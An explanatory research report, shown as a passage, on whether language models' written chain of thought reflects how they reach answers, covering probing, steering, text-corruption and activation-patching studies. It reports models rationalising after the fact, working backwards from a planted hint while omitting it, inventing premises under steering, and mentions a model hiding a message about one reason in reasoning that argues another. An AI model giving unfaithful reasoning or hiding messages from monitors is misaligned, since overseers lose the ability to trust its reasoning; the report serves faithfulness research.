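True overdetermination, where extra causes add nothing measurable, may be rare. In 2024, Mueller knew of cases of preemption in large language models but none of simultaneous overdetermination.

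### The student who knows the answer on sight

A good student taking an exam has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 centimetres. The student recognises the triangle and knows at once that the third side is 13 and the perimeter is 30, but writes out the derivation because the exam requires it, then hands in 30 as the answer.

Anyone who could look into the student's head before the writing began could predict the answer, but that wouldn't show whether the student later copied the 30 from the last line of the derivation or wrote it from memory. Either the derivation or the memory alone would have produced 30.

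The difference shows only when the remembered answer and the written derivation disagree. If the student mistakenly writes that the square root of 169 is 14, the derivation ends in 31. A student who relies on the derivation hands in 31, while one who relies on memory hands in 30. A careful student notices the mismatch and checks the working, so knowing the answer early can help catch errors in the derivation.

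*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model can behave like the student who relies on memory. The model miscalculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16, then adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides without mentioning the correction. The 13 can't have come from the faulty step, so the model must have reached it another way.

### An explanation need not be the only cause

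Even if the early answer produces the final one, the text may still be an accurate explanation. The blogger nostalgebraist makes this argument in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024) against a common test of faithfulness, which checks whether the final answer depends on the text alone.

According to nostalgebraist, passing that test is neither necessary nor sufficient for the text to reflect how the model reached its answer. It isn't necessary because the same internal reasoning may separately produce both the text and the answer, as when the model solves an easy question in a single pass. It isn't sufficient because the text could influence the answer in a way it doesn't describe. For example, a model could write an argument from reason B while hiding a message about reason C in its wording.

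The same post uses a thought experiment to discuss tests that alter the text. An experimenter asks you which language is most common in Paris, then takes control of your voice. You hear yourself say that Paris is in France and that everyone in France speaks Italian. You regain control in time to say the last word. If you say "French", you are telling the truth, but the experimenter records you as unfaithful because your answer doesn't follow from "your" reasoning. You would never have produced that reasoning, so the experimenter learns little about the explanations you normally give.

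For the easy question, the text doesn't cause the answer, so the reasoning is post-hoc in the causal sense. The argument shows only that post-hoc reasoning isn't necessarily misleading.

Barez and colleagues set a stricter standard, which requires each step of a faithful explanation to be causally relevant. They count a step as irrelevant if replacing it with its negation leaves the model's answer unchanged. They recognise that models often have redundant routes to an answer, and that this explains why altering a chain of thought often has little effect. They still conclude that the altered steps fail the standard. But this standard repeats the removal test, which would also imply that neither rock broke the bottle.

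They have a stronger case when they say that an explanation is incomplete if it leaves out a route that contributed to the answer. Even then, they describe reasoning that omits an internal shortcut as "lossy, not false". Zaman and Srivastava also separate incompleteness from unfaithfulness in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. They looked at chains of thought that count as unfaithful under a popular test because the text omits a hint that affected the answer. Many of these count as faithful under other measures, including more than half in some models.

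### Replacing the reasoning with dots or with a misleading version

Cox and colleagues' two text-replacement tests, cited above as evidence about commitment, are also directly relevant to the graph. Both used 50 correct replies for each of the 20 combinations of model and task.

In the test with dots, the words "So the best answer is:" came after the dots. The worked examples in the prompt kept their reasoning, so the model had examples of how to reason about the task but no reasoning of its own for the test question.

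GPT-5 created the misleading versions by editing each model's own reasoning, with changes as small as a negation or a swapped word, while keeping its style and length.

The table shows the percentage of answers that changed, with dots first and misleading reasoning second.

| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 4 / 52 | 2 / 70 | 14 / 62 | 10 / 78 | 6 / 78 |
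| Logical deduction | 2 / 40 | 20 / 38 | 0 / 18 | 0 / 30 | 10 / 36 |
| Social chemistry | 2 / 10 | 0 / 18 | 2 / 12 | 0 / 38 | 0 / 14 |
| Sports | 10 / 28 | 52 / 54 | 32 / 16 | 16 / 38 | 10 / 42 |

Replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 20% of the answers, apart from two results on sports. Cox and colleagues call removing the reasoning the direct test of whether the answer forms beforehand, and conclude that in most combinations the final answer doesn't depend on the text. The result supports a weaker claim, that the model can usually reach the same answer without the text. The text may still have produced the answer when it was there, just as Suzy's rock may have broken a bottle that Billy's would have broken anyway.

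An unchanged answer also isn't necessarily the early answer, because the model can still attend to the question after the dots and may work out the answer then. Qwen 2.5 3B kept all 50 of its answers on logical deduction, although the probe at the colon had an AUC of only 0.690 on that task. The model may have computed those answers after the colon without any written reasoning, or they may already have been in the activations at the colon in a form the probe couldn't read.

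The figures are also rough, since finding no changes in 50 replies is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. Cox and colleagues used only correct replies, so they left out every case where the reasoning had led the model from a right answer to a wrong one.

#### The exception on sports

With dots, Gemma 2 9B changed 52% of its sports answers, about the rate expected from random guessing. Yet the probe's AUC on the sports questions was 0.956, so an early answer could be decodable without determining the final one.

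The model's accuracy complicates the conclusion that it relies on its reasoning for these questions. It got 77.8% of the questions right without reasoning and 89.0% with it, so it must have got at least 66.8% right both times (77.8 + 89.0 − 100). That is at least 75% of the questions it got right with reasoning. With dots, it kept only 48% of those correct answers.

The dots did more harm than asking for an immediate answer. Cox and colleagues had expected them to make the task easier, because the worked examples still contained reasoning. Perhaps the unusual format confused the model or pushed it towards one of the options. Misleading reasoning changed 54% of answers, only slightly more than the dots did. If the model had based its sports answers entirely on the written reasoning, misleading reasoning should have changed nearly all of them.

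Qwen 2.5 1.5B's result on sports is even odder. Removing its reasoning changed 16 answers, while reversing it changed only 8. The difference may be chance, or the reversed reasoning may have kept enough true facts about the athlete to be more useful than no reasoning.

#### What misleading reasoning adds

On anachronisms, where the probes were near-perfect, the models usually gave the same answer without their written reasoning, but misleading reasoning changed more than half of each model's answers. For Qwen 2.5 7B, replacing the reasoning with dots changed three answers, while misleading reasoning changed 39. If both tests used the same 50 replies, at least 36 (72%) kept their answer when the reasoning was replaced with dots but changed it when the reasoning was misleading.

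This shows that the text can affect the final answer. If the early answer had prevented that, contrary text would have had no effect. The pattern matches the example with scores of 2 and 3, where removing the text leaves the answer unchanged but reversing the text changes it. If misleading text can push the answer one way, sound text probably pushes it the other way, although the test doesn't show this directly.

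On social chemistry, something other than the text seems to influence the answer more than the text does. Dots changed almost no answers there, and misleading reasoning changed far fewer than on anachronisms. In the numerical example, this would correspond to an early answer worth 4 and a text worth 3. It might also mean that the models found the edited reasoning easy to reject, since someone who reads an argument that keeping things clean is inappropriate can judge the action again.

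Cox and colleagues anticipate the objection that so many answers changed. They reply that whether an answer forms before the reasoning is a separate question from whether contrary reasoning can later override it. This is correct, and the fact that misleading text changed answers is not evidence against an early answer. But step 4 concerns what produces the final answer, and the overrides are more informative about that.

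The thought experiment about Paris shows a limit of this evidence too. The models answered after text they hadn't written, and a model may follow such text to stay consistent with what it appears to have written. Tests that corrupt the reasoning of other models have the same problem.

### Parallel routes inside the model

Studies of models' internal mechanisms have found that a model can reach the same output by several routes in parallel. In *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied Llama-2 7B, now an old model, on puzzles about invented creatures. A typical puzzle gives the premises that tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus, and the model must answer whether Max is bright. Because the words are invented, the model can't rely on facts it learned in training.

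They divided the model's written reasoning into ten small steps. At each step, they identified the attention heads that wrote the next correct word into the residual stream, then traced where those heads got it from. Several heads usually wrote the same word at once, all in the second half of the model's layers. Some got it from the question, some from the text the model had already written, and some from the worked examples in the prompt.

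The source of the word varied with the type of step. When the model copied a statement, it took the word from the question. When it drew an inference, such as that Max is a tumpus and therefore bright, some heads took the word from the earlier reasoning. So the model does use its own text, mostly where that text contains something the question didn't state.

The heads that drew on the worked examples could find the correct answer, but by an invalid route. An invented creature might appear in both an example and the question but have different relations to other creatures in each, so finding the right word in an example was a coincidence.

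This is evidence of parallel routes, but not of full redundancy. Dutta and colleagues deliberately left all the routes active while tracing them, so they didn't test whether any one would have been enough alone. They also traced individual words of the reasoning rather than a choice between an early answer and a finished chain of thought. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning research, similarly describes a mixture of step-by-step reasoning, parallel shortcuts and occasional rationalisation.

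#### Addition and a planted answer

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Barez and colleagues discuss two of the paper's cases.

To add 36 and 59, the model used both features that calculate and features that work like entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one, which doesn't match the computation.

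However, these parallel routes are not obviously redundant. A feature for "near 36 plus near 60" only narrows the sum to somewhere around 95, so another feature has to determine the last digit. Removing either would probably damage the answer, so the removal test would correctly identify both as causes. The explanation also came after the answer, so the case doesn't show whether a chain of thought written beforehand would have influenced the result.

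In the other case, the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but the researchers found that it had worked backwards from the hint. It wrote 0.8 as an intermediate value because that would lead to 4.

The planted answer may influence the final answer through the text. If so, changing the 0.8 might change the final answer, and the text would pass a test of causal influence even though the model had invented the step to fit the planted answer. This supports nostalgebraist's point that influence is not sufficient for an honest explanation.

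#### Self-repair

Preemption has a close parallel within a single run of a model. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), by McGrath and colleagues, describes how one part of a language model can compensate when researchers disable another. In the same year, Wang and colleagues found backup circuits in GPT-2 that take over when the main ones fail. Mueller classifies both as preemption. Because of these findings, Dutta and colleagues traced the routes in their model without switching any of them off.

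An unchanged output is weak evidence partly because of self-repair. After a researcher erases an early answer in one layer, a later layer may compute it again from the question. nostalgebraist compares this with tests that corrupt the written reasoning, where a model can still give the right answer because another part of the computation makes up for the damage. Researchers who study internal features regard self-repair as a nuisance and don't conclude that the features are deceptive, and nostalgebraist recommends the same attitude to written reasoning.

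These studies disabled parts of a network, not paragraphs of reasoning. They make it plausible that an early answer and the written reasoning are redundant, but they don't establish it.

### Sums solved before the text and during it

In *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) examined which parts of a problem models solve before they write and whether those early results affect the final answer. The problems are short chains of sums, such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The models write out each equation, fill in the known values and end with the value of A. They solved nearly all of the problems.

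The researchers trained a linear probe at every token position and layer to predict the value of each variable, using 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing. The table shows the best probe's accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B before and after the written reasoning began.

| Problem | Variable | Operations needed | Before the text (%) | During the text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3 | B | 1 | 99.7 | 100 |
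| | A | 2 | 54.7 | 100 |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, C = 4 + 5 | B | 1 | 99.2 | 100 |
| | C (not needed) | 1 | 99.1 | 34.5 |
| | A | 2 | 46.0 | 100 |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2 | C | 1 | 99.8 | 100 |
| | B | 2 | 49.0 | 100 |
| | A | 3 | 25.1 | 100 |

The model solved the single sums before writing anything, but completed the longer calculations only as it wrote. When the single sum came first in the problem, the probe could still decode its value before the text but decoded the two-step value only 52.1% of the time, so the order of the equations doesn't explain the difference. The nine models compared showed much the same pattern. The 100% scores during the text are less impressive because the model writes the values down, and a probe can then read them off.

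The variable C in the middle problem is decodable even though the model doesn't need it. The worked examples in the prompt showed that C was irrelevant, but the model computed it anyway and then didn't use it.

To see what the early results do, Kudo and colleagues copied activations between problems. While the model read a problem with B = 2 + 4, where the right answer is 7, they replaced its activations at the end of that equation with those from a problem with B = 2 + 3, where it is 6. They ran this on 2,000 problems under three conditions:

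| Activations replaced | Text | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| End of the equation for B | Written by the model | Always changed to match the copied activations |
| The closing "A = ?" | Written by the model | Never changed |
| End of the equation for B | Original text, forced on the model | Never changed |

The copied activations affected the answer only when the model could write its own text. When the original text contradicted them, the model followed the text every time. Kudo and colleagues conclude that the early result influences the reasoning, which then determines the answer. They detected no direct effect of the early result on the final answer.

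However, the copied activations came from the last number in the equation and the punctuation mark after it, so they probably contained that number, 3, as well as the precomputed sum, 5. The model may have copied the 3 into its text and done the addition again there. In that case, the experiment would show only that the text depends on the problem as the model read it, and the precomputed sum might have played no part.

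The forced text also had a large advantage. By the time the model had to answer, the text had already reached "A = 1 + 6", so only one easy addition was left. The early result was the value of B, not the final answer, A. Before the text began, the probes could decode A only about half the time, so on many of these problems the model may have had no complete early answer to give instead of the one the text led to.

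## What steering the early answer adds

Researchers can change a model's final answer by pushing its activations along the probe's direction, and this is the best reply to the doubts raised so far. In most of the models that researchers have steered, a push along this direction has a much larger effect than other pushes of the same size, whereas it should have no larger effect if the direction merely accompanied the answer. But a push can change an answer without acting on the early answer, so where researchers apply the push and how large it is both matter.

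### Pushing along the probe's direction

Cox and colleagues took the direction **w** that their probe had found at the colon. While the model wrote its reply, they added a multiple of **w** to the residual stream in the layer where the probe worked best:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}_t = \mathbf{x}_t + \alpha \mathbf{w} \quad \text{for every position } t \text{ after the prompt}$$

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". They took questions the model had answered correctly and pushed it towards the wrong answer, raising the strength in steps of 2 up to 20.

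A large push in any direction can damage a model, so they also pushed along random directions perpendicular to **w**, using vectors of the same length. A model that can no longer reason will guess, and guessing between two options changes about half of the answers. For random directions, the flip rate (the share of answers that changed) generally leveled off near 50%. Pushes along **w** changed more answers than random ones in every combination of model and task. The gap was widest for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the two largest models, mainly because random pushes had little effect on them.

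Strong pushes garbled many replies, and the flip rates cover only replies that the researchers' software could parse. The tests of random pushes also included questions the model had originally got wrong, where its answer may have been less stable. That would raise the random flip rate, so if anything the comparison understates the effect of **w**.

The exception was GPT-OSS 20B, the only reasoning model in the study. Cox and colleagues speculate that reasoning models are trained in a way that makes them depend more on the written text. The explanation may also be technical. GPT-OSS 20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many parallel sub-networks. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their own steering tests because this design needs a different steering technique. A failure to steer can mean that the method didn't work, as when Han and colleagues'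 steering failed its own check.

### Invented premises and conclusions that don't follow

Cox and colleagues then looked at what the models wrote when steering led them to a wrong answer. They had GPT-5-mini judge whether the reasoning contained a false premise and whether the conclusion followed from the premises. This gives four categories:

| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion doesn't follow |
|---|---|---|
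| All premises true | Sound reasoning | Non-entailment |
| At least one premise false | Confabulation | Hallucination |

In one case of confabulation, steering a model towards "yes" with strength 8 made it write a false claim that supports the new answer, that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In one case of non-entailment, Gemma 2 2B correctly wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit on a stand, then wrote that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

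An earlier, smaller version of the experiment steered Gemma 2 9B on sports questions at a strength of 8. GPT-4 classified 31 of 69 replies as confabulation and 34 as non-entailment, leaving four others. Results were more mixed in the later study, where a random sample of 200 classified replies contained 47 labeled confabulation, 40 non-entailment, 108 hallucination and 5 sound. When the same judge reclassified the sample, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time.

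Much of the difference probably comes from the wider range of conditions. The later study includes smaller models, logical deduction tasks (where hallucination was especially common) and much stronger steering. The share of hallucinations grew with steering strength. Still, more than half of the changed answers in the sample came with reasoning that was both false and irrelevant to the conclusion, as we would expect if steering caused general damage.

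Cox and colleagues argue that damage from steering can't explain the confabulations, because the false premises fit the new answer. This is convincing when steering pushes the model towards "plausible" on sports questions. To make it plausible that Messi shot a free throw, a false premise has to put Messi and free throws in the same sport, and a random error would rarely do that. The argument is less convincing when steering pushes the model towards "implausible", because almost any false denial would fit that answer.

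### Steering the choice to call a tool

Esakkiraja and colleagues had more success with their two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Their probes for whether the model would call a tool scored high before the first reasoning token, lower about 5% of the way through the reasoning, and nearly perfectly by the end.

They suggest that deliberation introduces uncertainty. The dip might also come from token position. At the end of the prompt, the model has read the whole request, while a token 5% of the way through the reasoning can be any word. The vector at that token doesn't need to encode the decision if later tokens can get it from another position through attention.

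The probe predicted the same decision before the reasoning as at the end in over 80% of cases, and its prediction at the end almost always matched what the model did. When the two predictions differed, either the reasoning changed the decision or the early prediction was wrong.

Their steering direction was again the difference between two averages, one for tool calls and one for replies without a tool call. They added multiples of it while the model read the prompt and while it wrote its reply. Each test used 100 new examples. "Suppressed" means steering stopped a call the model would otherwise have made, and "injected" means steering caused a call it would not otherwise have made. BFCL is the benchmark that combines requests no tool fits with straightforward ones.

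| Model | Benchmark | Strength | Calls suppressed (%) | Calls injected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 4 / 8 / 12 | 10 / 26 / 49 | 16 / 38 / 62 |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 4 / 8 / 12 | 6 / 12 / 26 | 11 / 32 / 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 4 / 8 / 12 | 10 / 9 / 11 | 3 / 13 / 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 10 / 20 / 30 | 9 / 27 / 58 | 29 / 52 / 79 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 7 to 79%. The top figure matches the table, but the table's lowest rate is 3%, or 11% if we count only the strongest pushes. The paper also gives the number of suppressed calls as 45 elsewhere, but this table has 49.

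As a control, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered with a true/false direction of similar size, taken from a set of logic puzzles. It changed no decisions in any model or benchmark, so the effect seems specific to the tool-call direction. But they tested only one other direction as a control, and they describe adding it only during generation, while the main tests also steered the prompt.

Qwen3-4B was harder to steer when it skipped the written reasoning. At the strongest setting, injection on When2Call worked in 62% of cases with reasoning and 29% without it, and the other three comparisons went the same way. If steering affected only the words of the final decision, reasoning shouldn't make it more effective. Some of the extra effect therefore probably comes from the words the model writes while reasoning or from the activations over those words.

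The decisions that steering changed seem to have been relatively close. In all eight combinations of model, benchmark and direction, the model's unsteered reasoning was longer on average for decisions that steering changed than for those it didn't. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, it averaged 420 tokens where injection worked and 158 where it failed. Longer reasoning suggests that the model was already less certain without steering, though length is only a rough sign of doubt.

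Two other language models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared the steered replies with the unsteered ones at the strongest setting. They agreed on how to classify 161 of the successful injections. In 156 of these, the steered model either invented support for the tool call or noticed a problem and dismissed it on weak grounds. For example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" when the only tool available set the volume. The model explained that it couldn't play the song when it wasn't steered, but set the volume to 100 when it was.

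Suppression had a different effect. Of the 88 successful cases the judges agreed on, only four involved invented support. In 61, the model deliberated for much longer or wavered between options. When a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, one steered model questioned whether it also needed the state, wrote almost three times as much as before, and then asked for more information. Suppression requires less invention because a doubt is enough to avoid calling a suitable tool, whereas calling an unsuitable one requires an excuse.

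*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* reports similar evidence from exam-style questions. It found that models from three families encode each option's apparent correctness at the last few tokens of the option and the delimiter after it. Steering with this "correctness direction" makes a model write false reasoning to support the option the researchers chose. The paper found less post-hoc reasoning on questions that need step-by-step mathematics.

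### Three routes from a push to an answer

A push can change the final answer in three ways:

- It can act on the answer words directly, as the model writes them.
- It can change the reasoning text, which then leads to a different answer.
- It can change the early answer, which then reaches the final one through attention without going through the text.

Step 4 of the argument requires the route from the early answer. Neither study isolates it, because both keep pushing while the model writes.

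| Study | Pushes on the prompt | Pushes on the reasoning | Pushes on the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| Esakkiraja and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Cox and colleagues add **w** only after the prompt, so steering doesn't change the vector at the colon or any early answer it holds, even when the model goes on to give the opposite answer. Steering adds the direction that represents an answer at the colon to later positions, where it competes with the original answer.

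A push could act on the answer words alone. Suppose the model's score for "yes" over "no" is −3 when it is about to answer, which gives "yes" a probability of 0.05 by the formula in the previous section. If each unit of **w** at that position adds 0.5 to the score, a push of strength 8 adds 4, and the probability rises to 0.73. The early answer and the text can stay the same.

Cox and colleagues acknowledge that part of their effect may work this way. Because they shuffled the option letters, steering would have to favour whichever option means "yes" rather than always favouring (A) or (B), but later layers might be able to match "yes" to its letter. They suggest stopping the steering before the final answer phrase, and leave this to future work.

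The invented premises are evidence that some of steering's influence on the answer passes through the written reasoning. If Messi were a basketball player, the new answer would follow, so the model may well have reached it from the sentence it had just written. But steering could also have produced the premise and the answer separately. To test this, researchers could turn steering off, give the model the reasoning it wrote under steering, and see whether it still gives the new answer.

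When a conclusion doesn't follow from the written reasoning, it suggests that steering affected the answer by bypassing that reasoning. The correct statement about limes supports "yes", so it can't easily explain why the model said "no". Cox and colleagues use such cases to argue that steering doesn't work only by changing the text, which is reasonable for these cases. But they also accept that the bypass could start at the answer words instead of at an early answer.

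A judge who reads the text may also miss influence that passes through it. Zaman and Srivastava found that hints in the prompt affected the answer partly through the written reasoning, even when the reasoning never mentioned them.

Zahedi and colleagues show that two kinds of edit can produce the same change. Their prompt lists countries with their capitals and ends with France, and they wanted Gemma-3-4B-it to answer "Tokyo". The first edit pushes the last token towards the word "Tokyo". With the direction that the output layer uses to score a word, this kind of push worked for at least 90% of items from about layer 7 of 34 onward. The second edit replaces France with Japan inside the model, at the token for France, and lets the model work out the capital. This worked for 73% of country pairs at the best layer, but it needed a different direction, an estimate of which change in that layer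 would make the later layers produce the word.

Both edits can make the model answer "Tokyo", but only the replacement changes what the model reasons from. The two directions for the same word had low average cosine similarity in the lower and middle layers, at 0.06 in layer 8 and 0.31 in layer 20. So we can't tell from a changed answer alone whether an edit altered the model's reasoning or only the word it was about to output.

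### What steering can cause and what normally happens

Even if steering acted only through the early answer, it would show that the early answer can determine the final one, but not that it does so when the model runs without steering.

The size of the push makes this problem worse. In the two-dimensional example from the start of this report, the average "no" was (1, 2), the average "yes" was (3, 1), and **w** was (2, −1). Adding **w** once turns the average "no" into the average "yes". Adding it eight times gives (17, −6), which is far from both averages.

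By the formulas in the two papers, Cox and colleagues' weakest push was twice the natural gap between the averages, and Esakkiraja and colleagues' was four times the gap. Steering at four times the gap changed only 3 to 16% of tool decisions. A natural difference between two prompts also involves other directions and layers, so it could have more effect than a push of the same size along one direction. But these experiments don't show that an early answer of normal strength would change many decisions.

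Smaller pushes can have no visible effect even when a probe works perfectly. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a direction from which a linear probe recovered the truth without error. In two test conditions, pushes of up to 8.6% of the typical vector's length had no consistent effect on how often the model answered truthfully. In one of those conditions, the model never answered truthfully without a push, so only an increase could have been detected.

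Steering itself can also make models behave unusually. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studied models that correct themselves partway through a steered reply. The models never did this on the same prompts without steering, in about 2,500 trials per model. A weak steering effect could therefore mean that the model partly compensated for the steering, and reasoning written under steering may not resemble the model's normal reasoning.

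A model may also not need the mechanism behind its direct answers when it reasons in writing. In *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026), removing three attention heads from a model that processes images and text reduced the accuracy of its direct answers to chance, but accuracy returned to 100% when the model used a chain of thought.

#### The subspace illusion

Some edits change an answer through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes this illusion for activation patching, which copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. The illusion can arise when researchers copy only the part of a vector that lies along a chosen direction, rather than the whole vector.

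Suppose a vector has two features. The first is a guess, which is 1 on "yes" questions and −1 on "no" questions but does not affect the output. The second is a dormant feature, which is 0 on every ordinary question but would affect the output if it changed. On one "no" question, the rest of the model gives "yes" a score of −2, and the dormant feature adds three times its value to that score.

A researcher now tests the direction **v** = (1, 1)/√2, which combines the two features. The vector for the "no" question is (−1, 0), and the vector for a "yes" question is (1, 0). Copying the part along **v** from the "yes" question gives

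$$(-1, 0) + \left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}} + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1)$$

| What the researcher copies | Resulting vector | Score for "yes" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | −2 | no |
| The guess | (1, 0) | −2 | no |
| The dormant feature | (−1, 0) | −2 | no |
| The part along **v** | (0, 1) | 1 | yes |
| The whole vector | (1, 0) | −2 | no |

The direction **v** predicts the answer because it includes the guess, and copying along **v** changes the answer because it includes the dormant feature. **v** therefore seems to both encode and cause the answer, although neither feature does both. Copying the whole vector has no effect, which shows that this appearance is misleading.

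The directions that Cox and colleagues and Esakkiraja and colleagues used are less vulnerable to this exact problem because they are differences between averages, and a feature that is always zero contributes nothing to an average. A direction that researchers find by searching for the largest effect on the output is more vulnerable. Even with a difference between averages, a push several times larger than any natural difference could still trigger computations in later layers that don't occur in ordinary runs.

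### Editing one position and then stopping

A better test would edit only the last position of the prompt, then let the model continue without further edits. The replacement vector should come from a real run on another question, so that it stays within the normal range.

For example, two sentences about an iPhone might differ only in whether the events happen in 1945 or 2015. The model reads the 2015 version, but the researcher replaces its vector at the colon with the one from the 1945 version. In the free-text condition, the model writes its own reasoning and answers. In the fixed-text condition, the researcher supplies the reasoning the model originally wrote for the 2015 version and asks only for the answer.

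| Role of the early answer | Final answer with free text | Final answer with fixed text |
|---|---|---|
| It has no effect | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| It works through the text | Changed | Unchanged |
| It bypasses the text | Changed | Changed |

Kudo and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, described in the previous section, shows the pattern in the middle row, but they edited an intermediate value rather than an early answer.

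It would help to add a condition with the original prompt and the text from the edited run. Let p(e, t) be the probability of the new answer, where e is 1 if the early vector is edited and t is 1 if the text comes from the edited run. Then

$$\begin{aligned} \text{total effect} &= p(1,1) - p(0,0) \\ \text{effect around the text} &= p(1,0) - p(0,0) \\ \text{effect of the text alone} &= p(0,1) - p(0,0) \end{aligned}$$

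If the four probabilities were p(0,0) = 0.05, p(1,0) = 0.15, p(0,1) = 0.60 and p(1,1) = 0.90, the total effect would be 0.85. Of this, 0.10 would come from the early answer without passing through the text, 0.55 would come from the text alone, and 0.20 would require both. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) examines such interactions as a hidden problem in activation patching.

A negative result would still be hard to interpret, because an edit can fail if it is made in the wrong layer. Zahedi and colleagues copied the vector for Japan into the position for Russia. The model answered "Tokyo" when they edited any layer up to 21, but "Moscow" from layer 22 onward, because information about the country had already reached later tokens. An edit at the colon could fail for the same reason.

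Steering also has to target the right position. When Zahedi and colleagues asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, "Texas" was readable both at the token for Dallas and at the answer position. On questions like this, replacing the state or country at the city token could redirect the answer 92 to 98% of the time, but the model didn't use the copy at the answer position. The colon might likewise hold a readable copy of an early answer that the model doesn't use because it fetches the answer from elsewhere in the prompt.

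Several studies from 2026 contain parts of this test:

- *StateSwap* (2026) replaces vectors only while the model reads a multiple-choice prompt and then lets it write normally. This avoids steering the answer words, but free text alone can't separate influence through the text from influence around it.
- *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) edits only the last prompt position before the model writes. It copies in vectors from the model's written reasoning, so it tests whether those vectors contain a solution, not whether the model had an answer before reasoning.
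- *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) keeps the response fixed and copies activations between two versions of a prompt. In a reasoning model based on Qwen3-8B, copying those over the question recovered 11.3% of the effect of changing the prompt. This has the fixed-text condition, but the edit covers a whole span of the question.

*Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison of free and fixed reasoning text. Steering reversed a reasoning model's decision about whether to answer a request in 39% of cases when its original reasoning was held fixed, and in 94% when it could rewrite that reasoning. The difference suggests that much of the influence depends on rewriting the text. But the steering continued at every position, so even the 39% could come from its direct effect on the final reply.

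## Cutting, corrupting and regenerating the text

Researchers can also test step 4 of the argument by changing the written reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. The text is ordinary input to the model, so these tests need no probe, layer or steering direction. If the answer changes, the text matters in some way. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the tests change only the text and the model may also be able to reach the answer without it.

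### Stopping early and planting mistakes

Two standard tests come from Lanham and colleagues, who applied them in 2023 to a 175-billion-parameter assistant model. The model answered multiple-choice questions from eight tasks and wrote about four sentences of reasoning for each question.

In the first test, researchers made the model answer after each sentence of its reasoning and compared that answer with the one it gave after the full text. In the second, another model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there.

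In one problem, 30% of a population own a TV and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. The planted mistake changed the 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which was not one of the options, and chose 4.67%, although the correct option was slightly closer to 6%.

The table covers four of the eight tasks. The last two columns show the approximate share of answers that differed from the original, averaged over the places where the researchers cut the text or inserted a mistake.

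| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic exam) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

The model relied heavily on its written reasoning for algebra questions but hardly at all for school science questions, which it could answer without reasoning. On LogiQA, reasoning barely raised accuracy but often changed the answer.

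On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters was more likely than the large model to change its answer after reasoning. In a separate test on sums, answers changed less often as the models got larger or the sums got easier. So how much a model relies on the text seems to depend on how hard the question is for that model.

Forced answering shows what the model would say if it stopped now, so it can miss the importance of a sentence that starts a calculation. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) asked a model how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits with four bits each make 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. In its thirteenth sentence, the model decided to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, which eventually led it to 19. When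 the researchers let the model continue from that sentence, it was much more likely to get the answer right than before. Forced answering misses this because the model has not done the conversion at that point.

A forced answer can also look settled too soon. Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) found in *Stop When Reasoning Converges* that five reasoning models wrote 41 to 52% of their reasoning after reaching their final answer. But stopping a model as soon as consecutive forced answers agreed lowered average accuracy from 58.0% to 35.1% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and from 81.7% to 23.2% for Qwen3-30B. Many of those answers were guesses that later reasoning would have corrected.

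### Corrupting one step

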